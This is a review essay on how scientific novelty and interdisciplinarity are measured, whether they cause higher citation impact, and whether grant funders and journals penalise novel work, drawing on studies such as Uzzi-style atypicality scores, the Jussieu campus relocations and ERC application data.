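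Differences between people affect both results. Shi and Evans compared papers by different authors, so scientists who publish in distant journals may simply be better connected or more talented. In Hill and colleagues' data, the bias makes outsiders look less successful, because people who make large pivots tend to write fewer hits in general. In one large sample, an increase in pivot from 0 to 1 was associated with a 7.5 percentage point drop in the hit rate across all authors, and a 4.1 point drop when each author was compared only with themselves. Differences between authors therefore account for less than half of the drop.

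Both studies start with published papers, so tough reviewing could inflate outsiders' hit rate, as it could for novel work generally. Shi and Evans think tough reviewing explains some of the success of surprising papers. In a 2019 version of their study, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, they warn that many combinations are nonsensical or doomed, and that scientists who deliberately pursued surprise would succeed much less often than the published record suggests.

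Hill and colleagues examined some of the missing papers. Of 1.07 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication), nearly all of those with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, compared with only about two-thirds of those with the largest. If the same were true of all large-pivot work, its hit rate would fall from 2.2% to about 1.5% once unpublished papers were included. (The supplement gives the reduction as two-thirds, but its own formula gives one-third.) Selection may therefore help explain the advantage Shi and Evans found, but accounting for it makes the pivot penalty larger.

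### Newcomers alone and among specialists

Hill and colleagues found the penalty even among researchers in their first three years of publishing, who have less expertise to leave behind. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng and colleagues, 2019) looked instead at how many papers people wrote. The most productive scientists changed topic less often than others during the first 12 years of their careers, but more often after that. Established scientists may have students and collaborators who make a move easier, although a scientist whose project is failing also has a good reason to switch.

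Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university. More than a third of the applicants applied in a different subject from their previous degree. After adjusting for grades and other qualifications, the average move between subjects was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission. Students who had changed subject also took longer to graduate.

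Their papers were about as successful as those of other students, and these students were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their class by citations. Moving may do less harm to a researcher's papers at this stage. But the university admitted these students more selectively, so they may have been unusually able. The top fifth is also too broad a group to show whether a few of them did something exceptional.

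Newcomers look better when success is measured by the disruption index. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that teams with a larger share of first-time authors tend to write more disruptive papers. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) finds the same for teams with more generalists (scientists who have worked in many fields), even after accounting for how many fields their papers cite. These findings are compatible with the pivot penalty, because a paper can score highly on disruption with few citations. First-time authors also aren't necessarily outsiders, since most doctoral students begin in their supervisor's field.

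Working with others helps, but it doesn't remove the penalty. In Hill and colleagues' data on papers from 2020, larger teams and teams with new co-authors produced more high-impact work, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots did worse. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was normal for their fields and often brought together people who had never worked with one another, but researchers who had moved furthest from their previous work still did worse.

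These comparisons don't isolate the arrangement that seems most promising, in which an outsider joins people who already know the problem. A new co-author can be just as unfamiliar with the subject as everyone else. Averaging also hides such teams. If a newcomer with a pivot of 0.9 joins three specialists with pivots of 0.2, the paper's average is just under 0.4, as if all four had made a modest move. Judging by the overall pattern, that paper would be more likely to become a hit than one the newcomer wrote alone, but slightly less likely than one by the three specialists. The average doesn't indicate whether the newcomer brought something the specialists lacked.

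Having a contact in the new field may help before any joint work begins. In the study of doctoral applications, a recommendation from someone who had published in the target subject seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty. That estimate was not statistically significant with the main measure of distance, but it was with two others. A specialist's support can reassure a committee that an applicant understands what the subject involves. It may also mean that the applicant has already started learning the subject from that specialist.

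## Do the measures capture novelty, and does novelty cause the impact?

Measures based on references capture some of what experts mean by novelty, but they miss many important discoveries. It is harder to tell whether unusual combinations cause higher impact, because papers that contain them also differ from other papers in ways that attract citations. The evidence closest to an experiment comes from studies of scientists who met for reasons unrelated to their research. Such meetings clearly lead to more collaboration, but the evidence that they lead to better work is weaker.

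### Comparing scores with experts' opinions

On F1000Prime, now called H1 Connect, experts recommend biomedical papers and attach tags to explain why. In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) used these tags to test two measures of novelty on 23,206 recommended papers from 2013 to 2015. They expected novel papers to receive the tags "new finding", "hypothesis", "novel drug target" and "technical advance" more often than other papers, but to receive tags such as "confirmation" no more often.

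One measure was a simplified version of the Uzzi score. Instead of shuffling citations, it uses a formula to estimate how common each pair of journals is:

commonness = (pairs joining the two journals × all pairs) / (pairs with the first journal × pairs with the second)

Suppose a year's papers contain 100,000 pairs, of which 1,000 include journal A and 2,000 include journal B. If five pairs join A and B, their commonness is (5 × 100,000) / (1,000 × 2,000), or 0.25, so they appear together about a quarter as often as expected by chance. As in the original, a paper's score depends on the 10th percentile of its pairs' commonness values. The other measure was the first-time score of Wang, Veugelers and Stephan.

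The table shows how the number of tags changed for an increase of one standard deviation in each score.

| Tag | Atypical combinations | First-time combinations |
|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7% | −4% |
| Hypothesis | +18% | +2% |
| Novel drug target | +59% | −4% |
| Technical advance | +29% | no clear difference |
| Confirmation | −13% | no clear difference |
| Good for teaching | no clear difference | +3% |

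Bornmann and colleagues therefore support the first measure and question the second. But atypicality explained very little of the variation in tags, so it is a poor guide to any single paper. The main analysis also adjusted only for the year of publication. Research on drug targets may routinely join pharmacology with cell biology, so the 59% could reflect the papers' subject rather than their novelty.

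At least some of the scores behind the result for first-time combinations must be wrong, because Bornmann and colleagues report a range of −153 to 303 and the formula can't produce a negative number. Sorting papers into three broad groups, which should make individual errors matter less, gave similarly poor results. The tags are also an imperfect standard for this measure, since experts gave "new finding" to 70% of the papers and a paper can report original data without combining anything unusual.

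A stricter comparison gave weaker support for atypicality as a measure of novelty. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, matched 874 *PLOS ONE* papers that experts had tagged as novel in some way with untagged papers. The papers in each pair came from the same issue and discipline and had the same number of authors. By the original Uzzi score, papers tagged as hypotheses or drug targets had more atypical references than their matches, but those tagged as new findings had slightly more conventional ones. Only the result for drug targets was significant at the 5% level. Even that may be less certain than it looks, because the analysis pooled five rounds of matching and so counted each tagged paper five times.

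### Would the scores have picked out prizewinning work?

The measures mostly don't capture novelty, at least in physics. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) tested both measures on 230,854 papers published in eight physics journals from 1985 to 2005. They replaced cited journals with 846 subject codes, which identify areas of physics more precisely. They also collected 61 papers that were linked to Nobel Prizes or listed as milestones by the American Physical Society's journals.

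On average, these 61 papers were no more atypical than the rest. Sixteen were in the most atypical fifth for their year, compared with about 12 expected by chance. None was in the top 1%, but fewer than one would be expected there by chance. The papers behind the 2007 prize for giant magnetoresistance, an effect that let hard disks store far more data, did not stand out on either measure.

Of the 61 papers, 44 had no first-time combination. The other 17 (28%) had at least one, compared with 12% of all the physics papers from 2005. This difference is weaker support for the measure than it looks, because the older papers were compared with a shorter record, so more of their pairs would wrongly have seemed new.

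Prizes reward important discoveries, which need not be unusual combinations. Fontana and colleagues object more broadly that novelty depends on how researchers combine pieces of knowledge as well as on which pieces they use. Butane and isobutane both have four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms, but they have different properties because the atoms are arranged differently. Like a chemical formula, a reference list gives the components but not their arrangement.

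Fontana and colleagues also shuffled the citations, keeping each paper's year, field and number of references. A measure of a paper's content should change a lot when its references are random. Atypicality scores did, but the distribution of first-time scores changed much less, and the link between first-time scores and citation impact was not significantly different. They conclude that first-time scores mainly reflect the structure of the citation network. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than their evidence supports, because the share of papers with a first-time pair rose from 12% to 21% after the shuffle, and their estimates are too imprecise to show that the link with citation impact stayed the same.

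They criticize atypicality for overlapping with disparity, the average distance between the fields that a paper cites. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91 in their data and 0.93 in the shuffled data, so the overlap comes from the formulas and not from anything particular to physics. Both also had similar relationships with citations, which rose with distance up to a point and then fell. The studies of atypical combinations and of distant disciplines described earlier may therefore partly measure the same thing.

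In a study of prizewinning scientists, Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.035 between novelty and interdisciplinarity. This result seems to contradict that of Fontana and colleagues, but the two are compatible because the studies measured interdisciplinarity differently. Tian and colleagues used the fields of the papers that later cited a scientist's work, whereas Fontana and colleagues used the fields that a paper itself cites.

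### Using the text instead

If reference lists leave out the arrangement, the paper's text might show it. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) argue in *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text* that references record earlier work rather than a paper's content, and that some cited works have little influence on the people who cite them. This criticism applies to the first-time measure, which Veugelers helped to design. They also point out that there is no established way to check whether new combinations of citations or keywords correspond to new ideas. They propose analysing the text with language-processing software.

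Simple text measures can do just as badly. Bornmann and colleagues also scored papers by the share of their keywords that were new to their subject that year. Papers with higher scores had fewer "new finding", "novel drug target" and "technical advance" tags. Text and reference measures may also capture different kinds of novelty. Kedrick and colleagues note that a paper can connect two concepts for the first time without citing an unusual pair of journals, and the reverse is also possible.

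Zhao and colleagues built a more elaborate measure for their *PLOS ONE* papers, using the standard subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical articles. They calculated three distances between each pair of terms. The network distance depends on which terms appear in the same articles, the semantic distance on how a language model represents their meanings, and the hierarchical distance on their positions in the library's classification. They then combined the three:

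distance = 0.750 × network + 0.073 × semantic + 0.177 × hierarchical

A paper's novelty is the share of its pairs that are among the most distant tenth. If one of a paper's three pairs is that distant, the paper scores 0.33.

This measure agreed with the experts better than the Uzzi score did, but the differences were small. Papers tagged as hypotheses scored 0.157 on average, compared with 0.135 for their matches. For all papers with novelty tags, the averages were 0.138 and 0.135, which is not a significant difference. The language model also contributed little, as the semantic distance received only 7% of the total weight. The weights reflect how much each distance varied between pairs, not how well it predicted experts' opinions.

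A language model can also classify the kind of novelty that a paper's authors claim. In *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to look for claims of new theory, methods and results in the introductions of 15,322 papers published in *Nature Communications* from 2016 to 2021. The model classified 61% of the papers as claiming only new results and 37% as claiming all three.

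Papers with only new results received about 19% more citations over five years than papers claiming all three kinds of novelty. They also had 43% higher odds of reaching the top 1% and 32% higher odds of reaching the top 10%. If the classification is right, more kinds of novelty do not mean more citations. New theories and methods may take longer than five years to be recognised, or readers may find results easier to cite.

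The classification is doubtful, however. Fewer than 2% of the papers fell into any other category, and only 41 claimed a new method and new results without a new theory. It seems unlikely that this combination is so rare, so the model may have made one broad judgement about each paper rather than three separate ones. In a check on 50 papers, it scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed labels. The study also adjusted for only four broad areas of research, so papers claiming only new results may be concentrated in heavily cited specialties.

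### Other reasons for the extra citations

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not show that novelty causes impact. One rival explanation is that novel papers have longer reference lists, which tend to go with more citations. Uzzi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Fontana and colleagues all adjusted for the number of references, but Larivière and colleagues did not in their study of distant disciplines.

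Adjusting for the number of references can remove the whole effect. In *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined 20,184 papers that were highly cited, uncited or published in *Science* or *Nature*. They scored a paper as more novel if fewer of its references cited one another. Papers with more citations had slightly higher scores, but the link disappeared after this adjustment.

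Uncited papers had the highest scores overall, which Liang and colleagues see as a sign that very novel work goes unrecognised. But their groups aren't comparable, because social science papers, which tended to score higher, made up 43% of the uncited group and only 4% of the papers from *Science* and *Nature*. The measure also gives the maximum score to a paper with just two references if neither cites the other.

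Larger audiences are harder to rule out as an explanation for the citations. A paper that draws on neuroscience and engineering may attract readers in both fields, even if the combination adds nothing. Comparing papers within a subfield, as Uzzi and colleagues did, accounts for differences in subfield size but not for extra citations from outside. In the study by Wang and colleagues, highly novel papers owed their eventual success to citations from other fields, which could happen whether their ideas were better or just reached more people. If they just reached more people, the unusual combination would still have caused the citations, but a funder looking for better ideas would be misled.

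Better scientists may also be more likely to try unusual combinations, perhaps because they read more widely or have less to lose from a failure. Most of these studies adjust for the number of authors, but that does not account for differences in ability. Zhao and colleagues included the authors' average h-index in their study of *Nature Communications*. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) This helps, but the h-index measures past citations rather than ability. Comparing papers by the same person is more convincing. Leahey and colleagues did this for interdisciplinary work, as did Hill and colleagues for changes of topic, but the main results for atypical and first-time combinations come from comparing different people's papers.

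Finally, authors can cite only papers they have noticed, so a famous name or journal brings citations whatever the quality of the work. Journal prestige is unlikely to explain the success of papers with many first-time combinations, since these papers tended to appear in less prominent journals. Fontana and colleagues also adjusted for the journal. Visibility may affect the expert tags too. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a paper's citation count could have influenced the experts.

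Unusual references may also be a by-product of a good idea rather than its source. Bornmann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Tahamtan and Bornmann interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers on the measurement of science. The researchers said their ideas had come from practical problems, conversations with colleagues and contact with other disciplines, and that they had cited the literature mainly to put the idea in context. If this is typical, adding unusual references to a finished paper would achieve nothing, and discouraging scientists from talking to people in other fields could do harm that reference lists would not show.

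### Bringing scientists together

Nobody can assign good ideas to scientists at random, but studies of meetings and office moves can examine what happens when something other than scientists' own choice determines whom they meet. These studies look at researchers who gained new contacts, whereas the studies of retractions and the pandemic described earlier looked at researchers who had a reason to change topic.

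In a randomised experiment published in 2017, Boudreau and colleagues put scientists from the same university in a room together for 90 minutes to share information. This made them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together, according to *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018). Because the groups were random, shared interests can't explain why these scientists met. But a joint application is only a plan for research, so this result doesn't show whether the work was any better.

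Catalini's own study followed the papers of scientists at the Jussieu campus in Paris. The campus was built with a great deal of asbestos, and from 1997 to 2014 a separate agency moved laboratories around the site to remove it. Laboratories often had little notice and little say in where they went. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs. Catalini compared each pair's joint work before and after a move with that of pairs whose distance apart had not changed.

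Laboratories that came to share a building were 3.5 times more likely to collaborate. The chance that a pair would publish together in a given year rose by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4% for all pairs. There was no sign of an increase before the move or in the first two years after it, which suggests that laboratories had not arranged to be placed near their intended partners.

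The increase seemed larger for pairs of laboratories whose earlier papers shared few keywords (1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for more similar pairs). These estimates are imprecise, but the pattern makes sense if scientists in similar areas already know of each other. Separating two laboratories had no clear effect on whether they collaborated. In a newsletter article about the study, Clancy argues that being close matters mainly for starting a relationship, and much less once people know each other.

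When neighbouring laboratories collaborated, they were also 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most cited quarter. They published fewer papers in the next quarter down and possibly more in the lowest, so their citation counts were more spread out. Among pairs with little in common, the most cited paper of the year received about 40 more citations after the laboratories became neighbours.

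This is the best evidence that bringing different scientists together can improve research, but the gain in quality comes mainly from laboratories that had already collaborated. The analysis compares each pair of laboratories' joint papers with the same pair's papers from another time. Laboratories that first worked together after becoming neighbours have no earlier joint papers to compare, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate, and it is uncertain whether these new partnerships did equally well.

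The gain may also have little to do with combining knowledge. Catalini suggests that neighbours can meet more easily, so they pursue some weaker ideas they would otherwise have dropped and put more work into the good ones. That would produce more papers at both extremes even if both laboratories had the same expertise. Dissimilar pairs gained more, which suggests that unfamiliar knowledge helped too, but Catalini calls this evidence only suggestive.

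Results for whole laboratories look more like an increase in risk than a general improvement. While a laboratory was away from its original location, its papers' average citations barely changed, but its most cited paper of the year received about 28 more citations and the standard deviation of citations rose by about 6.5. New neighbours are only one possible reason, since the moves also changed laboratories' facilities and perhaps their choice of projects.

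Moving people also has drawbacks. During the relocations, the share of a laboratory's campus co-authors who came from other laboratories fell by about two percentage points. Collaboration with neighbours increased, but not enough to offset the loss of collaboration with laboratories elsewhere on campus. After five or more years in the same building, the literature that new neighbours cited was also about 20% more similar, even when Catalini left out their joint papers.

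## Do reviewers and funders turn novel work away?

Funders seem to turn novel work away, at least when it is highly novel, but journals mostly don't. This may be because grant reviewers have to judge research that hasn't been done yet, while journal reviewers can see the results. It is much harder to establish whether grant reviewers are wrong to be cautious.

### An experiment with grant proposals

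The best-known evidence on funders comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), in which 142 researchers at an American medical school judged 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each evaluator rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, so each proposal got about 14 scores. The average score was 5.7. Evaluators and applicants did not know one another's identities. The top 12 proposals won $2,500 each and formed the basis for a call offering $1 million in seed grants.

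To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal about 12 of the standard subject terms used for biomedical articles. A proposal's novelty depended on the share of its pairs of terms that no article in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, had combined before. This measure resembles the one based on first-time combinations of journals, but it uses topics instead.

Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for subject, the applicant's record and features such as length. Nearly all of this penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, those with a little more novelty tended to score higher.

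The size of the penalty is less certain than it sounds, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read each proposal but not how novel it was. Before any adjustment, the correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, which implies a gap of about 0.3 points between the most and least novel proposals. The rest of the penalty appears only after an analysis of 689 scores, or roughly 50 proposals' worth, that adjusted separately for individual subject terms. With so many adjustments and so few proposals, it is hard to separate a proposal's novelty from its topic. An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reports a milder penalty, with a one standard deviation increase in novelty lowering a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

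The finding about evaluators' expertise is more secure, because it does rest on random assignment. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research. The gap between the closest and most distant evaluators was about one point. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws, while the merits of a proposal are plain to everyone. If only the closest experts' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved 32 places in the ranking. (Shuffling 150 proposals at random would move them about 50 places.)

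However, experts gave lower scores to all proposals near their own field, not just novel ones. The study found no sign that the penalty for novelty depended on the evaluator's distance from the topic. Giving novel proposals to less specialised reviewers might therefore raise their scores without improving their ranking against other proposals.

### Journals and finished papers

Journals seem to treat unusual work better. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing*, used records of manuscripts submitted to 49 journals: *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences. They measured novelty by the 10th percentile of the Uzzi z-scores and divided the manuscripts into fifths. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel. Conventionality made a larger difference,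 with a rate 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional, although *Cell* went against this pattern.

Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. They were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review, and more likely to accept them than less novel manuscripts with equally enthusiastic reviews. At *Cell*, the advantage in acceptance was 18.1 points. Reviewers' recommendations had little connection with novelty overall, though reviewers for the physics journals slightly favoured it.

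Missing manuscripts could account for some of this. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published reference list to score a manuscript, so they could include a rejected paper only if they found it published elsewhere. They lost about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions and kept only 6,785 of 44,350 manuscripts from the physics journals. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 novel and 1,000 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 200 of each. If 40% of the rejected novel papers and 60% of the rejected ordinary ones are found elsewhere, the journal appears to accept 38% of novel papers and 29% of ordinary ones, even though it accepted 20% of both.

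Teplitskiy and colleagues checked 2,778 *Cell* submissions for which they had the original manuscripts, and again found that novelty predicted acceptance. This makes it unlikely that changes to the reference lists during review produced the result. But these papers also had published versions, so the check can't show what happened to submissions that were never published.

Journals may take longer to handle novel manuscripts, even if they accept them readily. *Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a study of about 700,000 publications that found longer handling times for more novel papers.

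### Before and after the results

Both findings can be true because reviewers of a manuscript have seen the results. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which unbiased reviewers value research that changes what people believe. An idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubt it at first. The evidence in a finished paper can overcome that doubt, but an applicant with a surprising idea doesn't have that evidence yet.

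Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose reviewers give a surprising idea a 10% chance of being right and a familiar one an 80% chance. The familiar proposal looks safer to fund. Suppose both teams then get results that are 20 times as likely if their idea is right as if it is wrong. The surprising idea's chance rises from 10% to 69%, and the familiar idea's from 80% to 99%. The familiar idea is still more likely to be right, but reviewers' confidence in the surprising one has risen by 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the familiar one. An editor who wants papers that change minds would choose the surprising one.

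Another possible explanation is that weak novel projects failed before anyone wrote them up, leaving journals with a better selection than funders saw. The studies also measured different kinds of novelty. A pair of subject terms that has never appeared in the literature is more extreme than a few rarely paired journals, and the experiment found a penalty only for the most extreme novelty.

### The European Research Council

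Records from a large funder also show a penalty. The European Research Council (ERC) began in 2007 with an explicit mission to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, 2022) examined 8,717 applications from its first seven years, when about one in ten succeeded. They could not see the proposals, so they looked at the applicants' publications from the previous five years. About 14% of applicants had written at least one paper in the top 1% of their field by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's first-time measure.

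In the raw figures, these applicants did about as well as everyone else, but the study found a penalty after adjusting for differences such as field, country and number of publications. This makes sense because prolific scientists are more likely both to have written a highly novel paper and to win a grant. The table converts the regression results into chances of success for an applicant who would have a 10% chance without a highly novel or highly cited paper.

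| Papers in the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| At least one highly novel, none highly cited | 7% |
| At least one of each | 15% |
| At least one highly cited, none highly novel | 20% |

Having a highly cited paper (here, one in the top 1% of its field) helped applicants a great deal, but among applicants who had one, those who also had a highly novel paper still did worse. This disadvantage was smaller when Veugelers and colleagues counted the top 5% of papers by novelty as highly novel, or when they measured novelty by atypical combinations instead of first-time ones. This supports the idea that the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement between studies of funders and journals.

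Veugelers and colleagues stress that the penalty was larger for early-career applicants, but in the main comparison the difference between early-career and established applicants was well within the margin of error. The published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), reports that the penalty was also larger for applicants outside top institutions.

Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the difference in success rates was slight and that many applicants with novel records do win grants. Both points are fair, but with a fall from 10% to 7%, such applicants would lose three of every ten grants they would otherwise have won. Leptin agreed that proposals spanning several panels fare slightly worse. The ERC has removed feasibility from the first-round judging criteria because it was working against risky projects.

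Rejection may also discourage novelty. Among early-career applicants who reached the final round, those who were rejected became less likely to publish a highly novel paper over the next five years, while winners became slightly more likely to. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novel work is not rewarded.

A Swiss programme meant to promote breakthroughs had the same problem as the ERC. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science* (2021) found that scientists with novel records were more likely than others to apply to the programme, but evaluators rated them lower and they were less likely to get funding.

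### Interdisciplinary proposals

Interdisciplinary proposals face a similar penalty in Australia. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to a national scheme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose their project's fields from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. Bromham and colleagues arranged the fields in a tree and scored each proposal with a formula that ecologists use to measure biodiversity. A project in one field scores 0, and a project split evenly between very distant fields scores close to 1.

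Their model gives the chance of funding as

chance = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1.355 + 0.403 × score))

which is 20.5% for a score of 0 and 14.7% for a score of 1. Nearly all disciplines showed a decline. It remained after adjusting for the number of investigators and the type of institution. Bromham and colleagues did not adjust for applicants' track records, and they leave open whether the proposals were worse or the reviewers less able to judge them.

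Interdisciplinary researchers may do better at winning funding over a whole career. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (2021) examined 44,419 grants from the seven British research councils between 2006 and 2018. It compared interdisciplinary researchers with similar specialists and found that the interdisciplinary ones had less impact but won more grants in the long run.

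This is compatible with the Australian result. Counts of awarded grants leave out failed applications, so these researchers may have won more by applying more often. A person who works in several disciplines can also send each funder a proposal that stays within one. And the comparison covers only people who kept winning grants. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, studied 154,021 biomedical researchers and found that interdisciplinary work brings career obstacles. If these obstacles drive some people out of research, those who stay and win grants later in life may be unusually able.

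### A broad topic or broad references?

The effect of crossing disciplines on a manuscript depends on whether its topic or its knowledge base spans them. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* analysed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals from the same physics publisher that supplied data to Teplitskiy and colleagues. It used titles and abstracts to measure how many disciplines a paper's topic spanned, and reference lists to measure how many its knowledge base spanned. For example, a paper on the strength of an alloy has a narrow topic, but it has a broad knowledge base if it cites chemistry, statistics and computer science.

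Papers with topics one standard deviation broader were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while papers with a knowledge base one standard deviation broader were 0.9 points more likely to be accepted. Papers with broad topics tend to have broad references too, so looking at either measure alone understates its association with acceptance. Both associations were about twice as strong when the study analyzed the two measures together.

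Broad references also reduced the penalty for a broad topic. A manuscript one standard deviation above average on both measures had about 5% higher odds of acceptance than an average one, but lower odds than a manuscript with equally broad references and a topic of average breadth. The coefficients imply that the penalty would disappear only when the references were about 2.3 standard deviations broader than average, as few papers' are.

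This evidence suggests that the safest way to publish in a single-discipline journal is to take a question its readers recognise and answer it with ideas from other disciplines. But the effects are small, and about four in ten of the submitted manuscripts dropped out of the analysis, many of them presumably papers that were rejected and never published.

### Where the caution comes from

Funders usually rank proposals by their average score. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging hurts novel ideas because they seldom get consistently high ratings. A proposal with scores of 10, 8 and 2 averages 6.7 and loses to one with three 7s, even though one reviewer thought it outstanding.

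The argument assumes that novel work divides reviewers, but two of the studies above looked for this and didn't find it. In the medical school experiment, scores for the most novel proposals varied no more than scores for the others. Teplitskiy and colleagues found no extra disagreement over novel manuscripts. If reviewers agree that a novel proposal deserves a 4, the problem is their judgement, not the averaging, and adding reviewers would not help.

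Discussion can make reviewers more cautious. In two experiments, Lane and colleagues had 369 evaluators score 97 proposals, then showed them scores from other reviewers that were higher or lower than their own. According to a passage that Roberto quotes on a management blog, lower scores influenced evaluators more than scores that were higher by the same amount. Evaluators who saw higher scores wrote shorter comments, which were more about their own confidence or matching other reviewers than about the proposal. Lane and colleagues conclude that reviewers worry more about backing a bad project than about missing a good one.

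This would work against any proposal with an obvious weakness, novel or not. It would hurt novel proposals more if their weaknesses were easier to see, which seems likely when a method has no record of success. ERC panels also try to reach a consensus by discussion. One panel member advised applicants to remember feasibility and not be fooled by the motto about high risk. But feasibility may not be the main problem, since Boudreau and colleagues (2012) could link only a minority of the penalty to doubts about whether novel proposals would work.

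They favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas outside their experience. They found little evidence of self-interest. If evaluators were protecting their own work from competition, those closest to a proposal should have been particularly harsh when it was novel, but they weren't. The proposals were anonymous and scored in private, so this test can't rule out rivalry in a panel that knows the applicants.

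The evidence that the make-up of the panel matters is better for interdisciplinary work. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, argues that specialists may be unable to judge how a project plans to integrate its disciplines, even if they understand one of them well. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* cites work by Seeber and colleagues showing that the penalty for interdisciplinary proposals is smaller when funders don't organise panels by discipline. Its own results are consistent with this, since journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary favoured manuscripts with broad topics as well as those with broad references. Authors choose where to submit, though, so these journals may also receive better interdisciplinary papers.

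A policy brief on the website of the Research Council of Norway recommends more diverse panels, lighter workloads and teaching reviewers about the bias against novelty. Some evidence supports diverse panels. Warning reviewers about a bias is easy, but it will help only if the low scores they give novel work are mistakes.

### Are reviewers right to be cautious?

Reviewers could defend themselves by pointing out that novel work fails more often. Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this defence, because nobody observed the true quality of the proposals. They counter that if reviewers were accurately judging projects with uncertain outcomes, scores for novel proposals would have varied more, which they did not. This isn't convincing, because reviewers can agree on a project's expected value even when its outcome is uncertain, as people can with a lottery ticket.

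A higher failure rate also doesn't by itself justify lower scores, since the successes may make up for it. Among the published papers that Wang and colleagues studied, highly novel ones failed more often but still averaged 16% more citations than others.

Reviewers of proposals also have to consider projects that never produce a paper. If 90 of every 100 conventional projects lead to one, as in the earlier example, novel projects do worse on average once fewer than about 78 in 100 do, which is quite possible. For a funder who counts only papers in the top 1%, the threshold is only about 58. The same low score could therefore be sensible for a funder who wants a good average return but a mistake for one who wants breakthroughs, as the ERC said it did.

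The ERC's decisions give mixed evidence on whether panels were responding to real weaknesses. Among applicants with a highly cited paper, the penalty for novelty was clear in the first round, when panels saw a short proposal and a CV, but had almost vanished in the second, when they read the full proposal and outside reviews. This suggests that the first-round penalty came from a hasty reading of the applicants' records, perhaps because citations to novel papers arrive late. Among applicants without a highly cited paper, panels penalised novelty mainly in the second round, after reading the full proposal, as one would expect if some of those proposals were weaker.

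Decisions about people are harder to defend on grounds of quality. In *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move*, Fini reports that colleagues penalized interdisciplinary scientists more the better they performed. If evaluators were only guarding against poor work, they should have penalized strong performers less. Fini and three co-authors think the evaluators saw successful outsiders as a threat to the established order.

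A stronger test for grants would compare novel and conventional projects that received the same score and funding. If reviewers mark novelty down too harshly, the novel projects should outperform the conventional ones, because they had to be stronger to earn that score. Teplitskiy and colleagues came closest to this test in a study of manuscripts, which tracked citations to both accepted and rejected papers. More novel manuscripts received slightly more citations in the first year. Over five years, in a smaller sample, they received fewer, but this result depended on which other factors the analysis adjusted for.

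## How can a funder pay for variance?

A funder can pay for variance by choosing projects for their chance of an exceptional result rather than for their average result. This works if the funder backs many independent projects, the failures do little harm, and somebody can recognise the successes. Getting researchers to take part is harder, because each has only a few projects, and a failure the funder would hardly notice could end their career.

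### The arithmetic of the best result

Suppose a funder pays for *n* independent projects whose quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and only the best one counts. The expected quality of the best project is

expected best = average + *d* × standard deviation

where *d* depends only on the number of projects. The last column of the table shows how far the average could fall, in standard deviations, before it cancelled the benefit of a 20% larger spread.

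| Projects | *d* | Fall in the average that a 20% larger spread repays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |

The best of 100 safe projects with an average quality of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 should score about 75. The best of 100 bold projects with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 12 should also score about 75, so the wider spread makes up for an average that is half a safe-project standard deviation lower. With ten projects of each kind, the best bold project should score 63.5, compared with 65.4 for the best safe one. With only one project, the funder should expect 45 from a bold project instead of 50 from a safe one, and the wider spread doesn't make up for any of the difference.

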